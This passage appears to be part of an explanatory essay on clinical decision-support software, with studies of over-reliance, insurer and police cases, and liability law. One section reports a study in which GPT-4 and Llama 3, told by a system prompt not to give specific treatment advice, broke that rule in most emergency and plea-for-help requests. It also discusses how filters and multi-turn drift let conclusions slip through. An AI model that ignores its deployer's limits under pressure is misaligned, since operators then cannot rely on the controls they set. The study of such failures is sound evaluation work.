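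Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, showing participants two full sets of evidence and reasoning for opposite verdicts. The debate didn't help participants when the assistant was right or hurt them when it was wrong. The researchers note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and that many participants may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as the next longest display. Participants could also do their own research, so the debate may have had less to add. Dr. Lund is more like the fact-checkers in this respect, since she can examine Mr. Doyle and look up a guideline.

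A few studies have tried two-sided displays in medicine. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that gives an explanation for each possible outcome instead of recommending one and justifying it. For a suspected spinal fracture, a doctor might see one image marked with the signs of a fracture and another marked with the signs against it. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* tests methods of producing such pairs from X-rays. One method uses two models, one tuned to miss as few fractures as possible and the other to raise as few false alarms as possible.

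Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a similar design, in which clinicians weigh contrasting explanations as a judge would. Experienced users became significantly more accurate on complex cases, but less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because the display gave them too much to process. The gain for experienced users was barely significant (p = 0.045) and applies to one subgroup, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, the design would help inexperienced doctors least, although they are usually the most easily misled by wrong advice.

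Time is another obstacle. Judging a single COVID-19 claim took about 11 minutes, and Dr. Lund has seven for the whole appointment.

### Deciding before seeing the software's answer

A clinic can also keep the same display and change what the doctor has to do. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the software suggests. A system might make people wait before they can submit a decision, show its advice only on request, or ask for an initial answer before giving advice. These procedures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it.

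The procedures also made the software less appealing. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. That matters to a vendor who has to sell the product and to a hospital whose doctors may look for ways around it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the procedures than others did.

It is less clear that deciding first makes people examine the software's reasons. In the nutrition experiments, participants who answered first learned nothing from the explanations that followed. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that such people may think harder about what they already know, and so stick to it, without really combining it with the new information. If so, deciding first would lower the helpful switch rate as well as the harmful one. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions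 helped doctors considerably before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) also studied whether it matters if professionals, in this case veterinary radiologists, see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders with doctors. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, which suggests a hospital could have its doctors decide first without losing all of the software's benefit.

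Entering a provisional decision before seeing the software's answer may add little time. If Dr. Lund takes 20 seconds for each one, thirty patients would add ten minutes to her day. The clinic would then have a record of her initial judgments, which would make laundering harder because anyone could see which decisions she changed to match the software. The clinic could also calculate her switch rates. But if she knows the software is about to answer, she may type the first thing that comes to mind, and the record would then reflect less independent thought than it appears to.

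### Testing whether clinicians do the review

Clinicians who can review a recommendation don't reliably do so, and when they do, they don't reliably catch the error. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians could see a clue to the model's bias but mostly failed to use it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians did examine the evidence, but it sometimes made a wrong answer more convincing. Showing evidence without a verdict worked better for fact-checkers, but nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with doctors.

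Asking clinicians whether they find an explanation useful won't establish whether it helps them catch a particular product's errors. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while considering AI recommendations for treating sepsis. Explanations made them rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions. But some ignored the AI throughout, some accepted part of its advice every time, some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and others weighed its parts separately. Although all were equally able to review the advice, only the last group clearly examined it in detail.

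A usability test could measure separately whether clinicians can catch the software's errors and whether they do so in normal work. The software's maker would plant errors that the display makes visible, such as a blood pressure on the screen that doesn't match the one in the nurse's note. One group of clinicians would have unlimited time and instructions to look for mistakes. Another would see the same cases at a normal working pace, mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which contained errors. If the first group caught 90% of the errors and the second caught 30%, that would suggest clinicians are able to review the basis for the software's output but usually don't.

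The planted errors should be rare, so that they don't make the clinicians unusually alert. If 100 clinicians each judged 40 cases, with an error in one case out of 20, each would see two errors on average, and the test would still produce 200 chances to catch one. A comparison group that saw the recommendations without any explanation would show whether the explanation helped.

The maker could also plant false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled an AI's reasons for its insulin doses in ten cases, so that each factor had the wrong contribution beside it, and did not tell the clinicians. For Mr. Doyle, the screen might list his normal BNP as raising his risk and his smoking as lowering it. If doctors accepted "Start a blood-pressure drug" just as often with that explanation as with the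 correct one, they would not be basing their decision on the explanation.

Once a product is on sale, a hospital can log whether clinicians open the supporting documents. It can then identify those who never review them, though it can't tell from the log whether the others read what they opened.

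## Does the restriction hold in everyday use?

The makers of Dr. Lund's calculator fixed what its screen can show, so it can't break a rule about its output. A language model composes a new answer each time, so a clinic that wants it to stop short of a conclusion has to rely on instructions, filters or some other control. Even when the software follows the rule, an insurer or a police department can call its output advisory but treat it as the decision in practice.

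### Keeping a language model to the rule

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether instructions are enough to enforce the restriction on the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorized it, and that it must not replace or direct a clinician's judgment. They also said that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break this rule, especially in an emergency.

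The researchers then asked for advice about preventive care, next about an emergency, and finally pressured the model with a plea for help. They did this five times in each of five specialties, so each model gave 25 responses to each kind of request. The emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke and opioid overdose.

| Request | GPT-4 responses that broke the rule | Llama 3 responses that broke the rule |
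|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 (100%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Plea for help | 20 of 25 (80%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

These figures come from the preprint. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), reaches the same general conclusion, that the models readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices.

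Llama 3's final answers on preventive care all followed the rule, but in four of the 25 cases it first wrote advice that broke it. An apology quickly replaced that advice, presumably because of a separate filter. A doctor watching the screen could have read the advice before it disappeared.

The models' recommendations in emergencies were mostly sensible. GPT-4 advised epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone for opioid overdose, which are the standard treatments. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems too generous, because their table of selected recommendations lists "give aspirin" as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Unless the table contains a mistake, some of that advice was bad, since aspirin does nothing for an overdose and doctors normally rule out bleeding in the brain with a scan before giving it for a stroke.

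GPT-4, at least, broke the rule in the cases where obeying it could have done the most harm. A doctor whose patient can't breathe needs to be told to give epinephrine, and a balanced list of considerations would waste time. The FDA's guidance would let software make that recommendation, but only if it is regulated as a medical device. The experiment is good evidence that a maker can't secure the exemption just by pasting the FDA's language into a prompt, but it isn't evidence that patients would be safer if the models complied.

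Both models are very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 would do. Newer models generally follow instructions better, but they may still have trouble with this one because it conflicts with the patient's obvious need and the distinction it depends on is unclear. The prompt allowed recommendations but not specific ones, and the FDA's own examples don't apply that distinction consistently.

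A maker who wants a firmer guarantee can take the decision away from the model, as UpDoc does with its fixed protocol. A maker of exempt software could have the model fill in a form with spaces for risk factors, studies and missing tests, but none for a recommendation. But a form would limit what doctors can ask, and they like language models partly because they can ask them anything. The FDA authorizes a device for a particular use, while a language model will answer questions far outside that use, so Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need either better ways to constrain the output or a new kind of authorization for general-purpose advice.

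Another option is a filter that checks every answer before the doctor sees it. Suppose 2% of a model's answers state a conclusion and the filter catches 90% of them. Dr. Lund sees thirty patients a day, and if she asks five questions about each, a conclusion still reaches her about once every three days. That may be tolerable, but the filter also needs a definition of a conclusion, and it will block some harmless answers.

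Many products have no such controls. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, describe health applications that were built on language models and already on sale, including some that gave guidance to clinicians. General-purpose models usually carry a disclaimer against using them for clinical decisions, but *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions anyway. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. This is a legal argument, not a test of the product, but it identifies the weakness of a disclaimer, which may affect how a regulator classifies the software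 but does not change what the software writes.

### How a conversation drifts

A long conversation can arrive at a recommendation even if no single answer contains one.

Suppose Dr. Lund's clinic replaces the calculator with a chatbot that lists Mr. Doyle's three options without ranking them. She asks which one lowers his risk most, and it gives the figures, which slightly favour the drug. She asks whether his dizziness matters. It replies that some blood-pressure drugs are more likely than others to cause dizziness on standing, and names the class with the fewest reports of it. She asks for the usual starting dose in that class for a man of 58. The chatbot gives a number, and she can now write the prescription.

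Each of those answers could have come from a reference book, and a rule that classifies outputs one at a time would allow them all. Together they supplied the treatment, the type of drug and the dose. The FDA raised this kind of drift in its August 2026 discussion paper, but Criterion 3 offers no obvious way to measure it.

It isn't clear, though, that anything has gone wrong here. Dr. Lund chose every question, much as the doctor does in Miller's evaluative AI, and she brought in the dizziness, which the software had not been given. Now suppose that after her first question the chatbot adds that most patients like Mr. Doyle start with a drug, offers to compare two of them, and then offers to draft the prescription. The outcome is the same, but the chatbot has suggested every step after the first. Whether the decision still rests on her judgment depends largely on whether she or the software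 narrowed the choice at each step, which a transcript would show.

Length also gives the model more opportunities to slip. If each answer has a 2% chance of naming an action outright, a conversation of 20 answers has a

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

chance of containing at least one that does. This assumes that slips are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that has named a drug once will tend to build on it. Either way, a test that scores single answers would report that the model keeps to the rule 98% of the time, which is true and quite misleading.

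The test by Weissman and colleagues had only three requests in each conversation, and the plea for help produced fewer breaches than the plain question about an emergency. So a doctor doesn't have to pressure a model to get a conclusion from it. To measure drift properly, a maker could record simulated consultations, remove the doctor's final decision, and give the transcripts to other doctors with the question "What is the software recommending?" If nine out of ten name the same drug, the conversation was conclusory, even if no single sentence was.

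### Cigna's PxDx

The institutions with the best-documented problems mostly used much simpler software. The FDA's restriction doesn't govern insurance claims, policing or child welfare, but organizations in all three have used software they described as helping a human decide.

The American insurer Cigna describes its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case. Cigna says PxDx compares the codes on a claim with a company policy that specifies which diagnoses justify a given test or treatment. By its account, the software flags claims that don't match and sends them for sign-off to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who makes the decision. In another filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all.

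*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal records and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through this process, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one doctor. One former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and former employees said the medical directors did not see patients' records.

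One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a deficiency, which the test confirmed. A medical director who had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month signed the letter telling him that the test was not medically necessary. If the records are accurate, the director spent about a second on a result that the letter presented as a doctor's decision, which is about as close as a real case comes to laundering of judgment as defined earlier.

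Cigna disputes much of this. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It also says PxDx was designed to speed up approvals, and that its directors will overturn a denial if an appeal shows the service was necessary. Correctly matching a code against a written policy may need little medical judgment. But a code leaves out much about the patient, and relying on appeals leaves the patient, rather than the doctor who signed the denial, to find the mistake.

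In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna go ahead. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because medical directors use PxDx. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the promise can't mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding on whether Cigna's doctors worked this way.

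In the same order, the judge ruled against three of the six patients because the evidence indicated that their insurance claims had not gone through PxDx. Cigna's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a particular letter and that none existed for those three, and the patients produced nothing to contradict her. The judge also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits.

The case is still far from a verdict. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the suit can proceed on behalf of a class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

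### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx flagged particular claims for denial, whereas nH Predict, the tool in the UnitedHealth case, only makes a forecast. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed it to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the tool compares the patient with about six million others in a database and produces a number of days.

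Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he needed more and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to wrongfully end or refuse such coverage, without reasonable standards for judging each patient's needs.

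UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum rejects this. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says that qualified physicians make the decisions about medical necessity, "not AI", and that nH Predict helps families and caregivers plan a recovery. Taken by itself, the output fits that description, because "20 days" is a score, not an instruction to stop paying on day 21.

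The more serious allegation is that managers turned the number into a target for employees. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline.

For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would leave no room for disagreement. A target for an employee's whole caseload would leave slightly more. With 50 patients and 1,000 projected days, the employee could be off by a total of ten days, and one patient who needed ten extra days would use up the allowance. After that, each extra day for one patient would have to be offset by a shorter stay for another. If the report is right, the restriction on outputs would have made no difference here, because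 the software gave a forecast and management told employees to follow it.

The 90% error rate that many accounts attribute to nH Predict calls for more caution. As Potter explains, the complaint derives it from the share of appeals that patients won, and also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 patients refused care, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 were wrongly refused, and people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common across the private Medicare plans these patients had joined. In 2023 those plans denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That reflects badly on the plans, but it doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed.

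The remaining claims in the lawsuit depend on a promise much like Cigna's. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but the judge refused in September 2025. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents going back to January 2017, including its policies for these claims. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies every allegation that it doesn't expressly admit. The court has not yet decided who or what made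 the coverage decisions.

In both suits the patients have sued the insurer rather than the doctors who signed, so neither fits Elish's moral crumple zone very well.

### A face recognition match labelled as a lead

Police departments that use face recognition often label a match an investigative lead, which officers may follow up but may not treat as proof of identity. A match with this label is a very clear example of a non-conclusory output, since the label is a warning against drawing the conclusion.

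In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran an image from the security video through face recognition software, which matched it to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report to Detroit's police called the match "an investigative lead only" and stated that it was not probable cause for arrest. The police showed a lineup of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked him. Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him overnight. He was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case.

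The police had formally followed the label by treating the match as a lead and then getting a human identification, but that identification was hardly separate evidence. The software had searched millions of photographs for a face that resembled the one in the video. The contractor, who knew the thief only from the same video, then had to say which of six faces resembled him most. Nobody had chosen the other five through such a search, so the man the software had selected was very likely to be picked even if he was innocent. Her identification mostly repeated the software's match.

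When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a lineup that follows directly from one. The lineup condition means that police need evidence the software did not help produce. One case can't show how often officers treat a lead as an identification, because when they check a bad lead and drop it, nobody sues and the public never hears of it.

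### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Evidence of people correcting software comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the county has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will come to the agency's attention again or be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

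After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and used the fault as a natural experiment. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which workers had a real choice.

The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they investigated more of the high-scoring ones and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

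| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was right or too high | About 30% |

The evidence is much better for scores that were too low. Workers who saw a score of 11 to 15 investigated about twice as often when the true score was higher, although nothing on the screen showed this. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The results of social workers' visits suggest that these decisions were right. Among visited families in the 11–15 range, more than half of the cases with underestimated scores led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

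They did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake, only nine percentage points below the rate for all labelled cases. Some of those cases may have warranted investigation, because the errors were often small and a true score of 17 is still high. But outside the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of overestimates.

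The difference is consistent with how much effort each choice took. A worker could investigate a low-scoring case without asking anyone, but had to involve a supervisor to close a labelled one. Fear may also have mattered, because a needless visit is unpleasant for a family but a missed case can be fatal. The study can't separate these explanations because the labels were not assigned at random.

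The type of mistake also matters. In many cases, the live database wrongly returned a zero, for instance for a family's past contacts with the agency, but the workers could open the same records and see the correct history. They might well have missed a wrong weight inside the model. The corrected scores are only what the model should have displayed, not the truth about each child, and some of the records had changed by the time the researchers recalculated the scores.

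De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The workers also saw only the score. The researchers suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers not to look at the original records.

### What made it possible to disagree

The four cases differ most in the conditions under which a person could have disagreed with the software, and only some of those conditions are documented.

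| | PxDx | nH Predict | Williams's arrest | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Flag that a claim doesn't match policy | Predicted days of care | Match labelled as a lead | Score, plus a label on the highest risks |
| Time per decision | 1.2 seconds on average in internal records; Cigna disputes this | Not established | Months | Enough to look through the records, according to the researchers |
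| Effort to disagree | Former employees describe approving denials with a click, without opening files | Reported risk of discipline for missing the target | More detective work | Supervisor's approval to close a labelled case, otherwise none |
| Target for agreement | None reported | Reported goal of staying within 1% | None known | None reported, though guidelines strongly encouraged investigating the top scores |
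| Other information | Patient's file not opened, according to former employees; Cigna says directors saw codes, policy and basic details | Disputed | Available, but the lineup relied on the same video | The call itself and the family's full records |
| Standing of the evidence | Internal records that journalists saw; lawsuit undecided | Press reports and allegations; lawsuit undecided | Documented; city settled | Published analysis of the county's data |

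The form of the output doesn't explain how the results differed across these four tools. All four gave output that a regulator could call non-conclusory. The Allegheny label was the most directive, yet workers who saw it still closed about a third of the cases.

Reviewers need time to exercise judgment, but time alone isn't enough. A doctor can't review anything in 1.2 seconds, so if the records are accurate, the PxDx sign-off could not have been a judgment. Detroit's police had about ten months between the match and the arrest, but they lacked a second source of information or didn't look for one. The hotline workers had enough time and used a source of information independent of the score.

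A target for agreement is probably the most damaging of the conditions, because it penalizes people for using whatever time and information they have. It's also the easiest for an outsider to overlook. A regulator who inspected only nH Predict's software would see a harmless forecast and no sign of the target. If Dr. Lund's clinic began to pay bonuses for treating patients above the 10% line, "18% over ten years" would become an instruction to prescribe, even though the display hadn't changed.

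These comparisons are biased because they include only cases that became public. PxDx, nH Predict and Williams's arrest became public because somebody complained, while the Allegheny study exists because the county disclosed its own fault and shared its data. An organization willing to do that may also let its staff disagree. There are probably insurers whose doctors read the files, and hotlines whose workers copy the score, that have not appeared in a lawsuit or a journal.

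## Who is responsible when the software only advised?

The patients in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases sued the insurers, but when the complaint is about treatment, American law usually starts with the doctor. Suppose again that Dr. Lund prescribes the blood-pressure drug, and Mr. Doyle faints and breaks his hip. To win a malpractice case, he has to show that she fell below the standard of care and that this caused the fracture. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in her field would have done in the same situation. If a competent doctor would have asked about dizziness before prescribing, Dr. Lund can't defend herself by pointing to the 18% on the screen.

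Courts have decided very few cases about AI in patient care, so lawyers mostly reason from general principles. Price, Gerke and Cohen did this in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their analysis reduces to four situations in which a patient is harmed.

| Software's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not liable, even if the advice was wrong for this patient | Probably liable |
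| Something other than standard care | Probably liable | Probably not liable, even if the advice was right |

In all four, the result depends on whether the treatment was standard, not on what the software advised. A cautious doctor would therefore use software only to confirm what she already planned to do, and ignore it in the unusual cases where it might help most. This could change if doctors come to rely on a program so widely that using it becomes part of standard care.

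A score doesn't fit the table well, because "18% over ten years" isn't a recommendation that Dr. Lund can follow or reject. But it does leave a record, which makes prescribing the safer choice for her. If she doesn't prescribe and Mr. Doyle has a heart attack, his lawyer can show the jury that she saw the risk and didn't treat it. If she does prescribe and he faints, the same 18% helps her explain why she did.

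Her clinic may be liable too. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and a clinic can itself be negligent, for instance by continuing to use a program after staff have reported errors.

### Suing the maker

Mr. Doyle could also sue the company behind the calculator. Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful. But courts have hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. The court contrasted the book with an aeronautical chart, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims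 proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies for defects in its app, but not for the ideas its chatbot expressed.

Software that gives smoking the wrong weight looks like a faulty compass, while a display that lists studies for and against a drug looks more like the encyclopedia. If courts keep this distinction, makers may become harder to sue as their software draws fewer conclusions, even when its choice of studies caused the harm. The European Union has removed much of this doubt by expressly including software in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

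American makers of prescription drugs and devices have another defence, the *learned intermediary* rule. A maker usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who can then decide how to treat them. If courts extend the rule to decision support, the documents that satisfy Criterion 4 will also protect the maker. If the maker disclosed on page 14 that few of the smokers in the validation study were over 55, it can argue that Dr. Lund had the warning and chose to rely on the score anyway.

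Whether the software is a device usually makes little difference to its maker's protection from state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims about the safety of a device that has premarket approval. Its earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) generally denies that protection to devices with only a 510(k) clearance, which is how most AI devices reach the market. Non-Device CDS doesn't get the protection either, because the law that provides it applies only to devices. A maker that stays outside FDA regulation therefore avoids the review and usually gives up no protection. But Mr. Doyle loses a source of evidence, because the FDA will have no file on how the company tested the calculator.

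Device status doesn't settle the malpractice question either. Relying on the software for this patient could be unreasonable even with FDA clearance. A lack of clearance doesn't show that Dr. Lund was careless, but a lawyer would certainly ask what her clinic had done to check a program the FDA hadn't reviewed.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Juries don't always apply the standard of care the way lawyers expect. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an experiment in which participants read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice, and whose patient then came to harm. They rated whether most physicians, or a reasonable one, could have made the same decision. As expected from the table, they judged physicians who accepted standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But they judged physicians who rejected nonstandard advice, and so gave standard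 care, no more favourably than those who accepted it. Rejecting the software's advice seems to have hurt physicians' ratings even when they followed normal practice.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested a case much closer to a flag. In one of its two scenarios, 652 American adults each read one of five versions of a story about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

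| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants saw how often it misses problems | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants saw how often its flags are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. An AI that also missed the bleed helped the radiologist's case little, if at all (the gap between 56.3% and 50.0% could be chance), but an AI that caught it hurt the case considerably. A second scenario, about a missed cancer, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

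These figures give a rough idea of how the threat of a lawsuit could affect a doctor who disagrees with her software. Let $c$ be her confidence that it is wrong. If she follows it, she makes a mistake with probability $c$ and loses half of the resulting lawsuits. If she overrides it, she makes a mistake with probability $1-c$ and loses about 73% of them. Overriding is legally safer only if

$$0.50\,c > 0.73\,(1-c)$$

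which means that $c$ must be above about 59%. A doctor who cared only about the patient would override at 50%, if both mistakes were equally harmful. Telling jurors the error rates makes her less likely to lose either way, but leaves the break-even point at 59%, because it lowers both risks by about a third. The calculation assumes that jurors would treat any case of following wrong advice like the missed bleed, which the experiment didn't test.

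The AI in this experiment only flagged the scan, without telling the radiologist what to do. A rule that limits software to flags would therefore leave this legal pressure in place.

According to Penn State Health News (2026), a follow-up study by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, showed that perceived liability depends on how AI fits into the clinician's workflow. In the scenario, a patient with a suspected stroke had a scan to rule out bleeding. The radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that fewer participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan twice, first alone and then with the AI's result, than when the radiologist had read it only once, with the AI.

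That gives radiologists a legal incentive to decide before seeing the software's answer, which may also reduce over-reliance. But it rewards following the procedure, even without careful thought. A radiologist who glances at the scan for three seconds, opens the AI's result and glances again has also done a double read, and unless somebody logged the times, jurors would not know how brief the reads were.

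All of these participants judged short written cases without expert testimony, a judge's instructions or deliberation with other jurors, any of which could narrow the gaps. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. But lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do, and a doctor may override the software less often just because she believes jurors think this way.

### What doctors and developers asked of the FDA

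Doctors' organizations have long complained that responsibility for AI falls mainly on them. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services finalized a rule against discrimination through tools that support clinical decisions. According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, said that if an algorithm leads to discrimination, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now." He exaggerated, since the rule also covers hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. But he was right that it places the duty on those who use an algorithm and not on the company that built it.

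In October 2026, hospitals' and doctors' groups responded to the FDA's request for comments on generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these groups want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

That argument holds for only some errors. Only the maker has the data to discover that smoking should count for 1.2 instead of 0.7. Only Dr. Lund can find out about the ibuprofen, and only her clinic can give her more than seven minutes. The AMA's own liability framework, published on 29 October, fits this better because it splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

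The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms under which a buyer agrees to cover a vendor's legal losses. Suppose a jury awards Mr. Doyle $400,000 and finds the calculator's maker 60% responsible. With such a clause, the clinic could have to pay the maker's $240,000 as well as its own share, which would undo the jury's division of responsibility.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI companies as well as health systems, asked the FDA to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when it judges how harmful a wrong output could be. On that approach, a device would face lighter requirements because Dr. Lund reviews its output. This is reasonable only if she catches many of its errors, so the maker should have to show how many she catches. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque,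 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the medical device companies' lobby group, had earlier considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought that its review routes needed updating.

The FDA can't give the provider groups everything they want. It can require more testing, clearer warnings and monitoring after sale, but state law mostly determines who pays an injured patient. RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory panel on generative AI disagreed about whether the agency should deal with accountability. New duties for device makers also wouldn't apply to exempt software, and would give companies another reason to keep their products exempt.

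In its discussion paper, the FDA considers testing whether a device performs at least as well as a reference clinician on the same task, which could indirectly affect lawsuits. Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how this would fit with liability for harm. A doctor who followed a device that had passed the test could argue that she had, in effect, consulted a competent colleague. If she overrode it, she would have more to explain, and the 59% would probably go up.

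### A credit score that counts as a decision

Under American law, responsibility depends mostly on what the doctor did, while the FDA considers what the software is meant to show. European data protection law has a test based on how much influence an output has. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing.

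SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A woman who failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It described the method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions.

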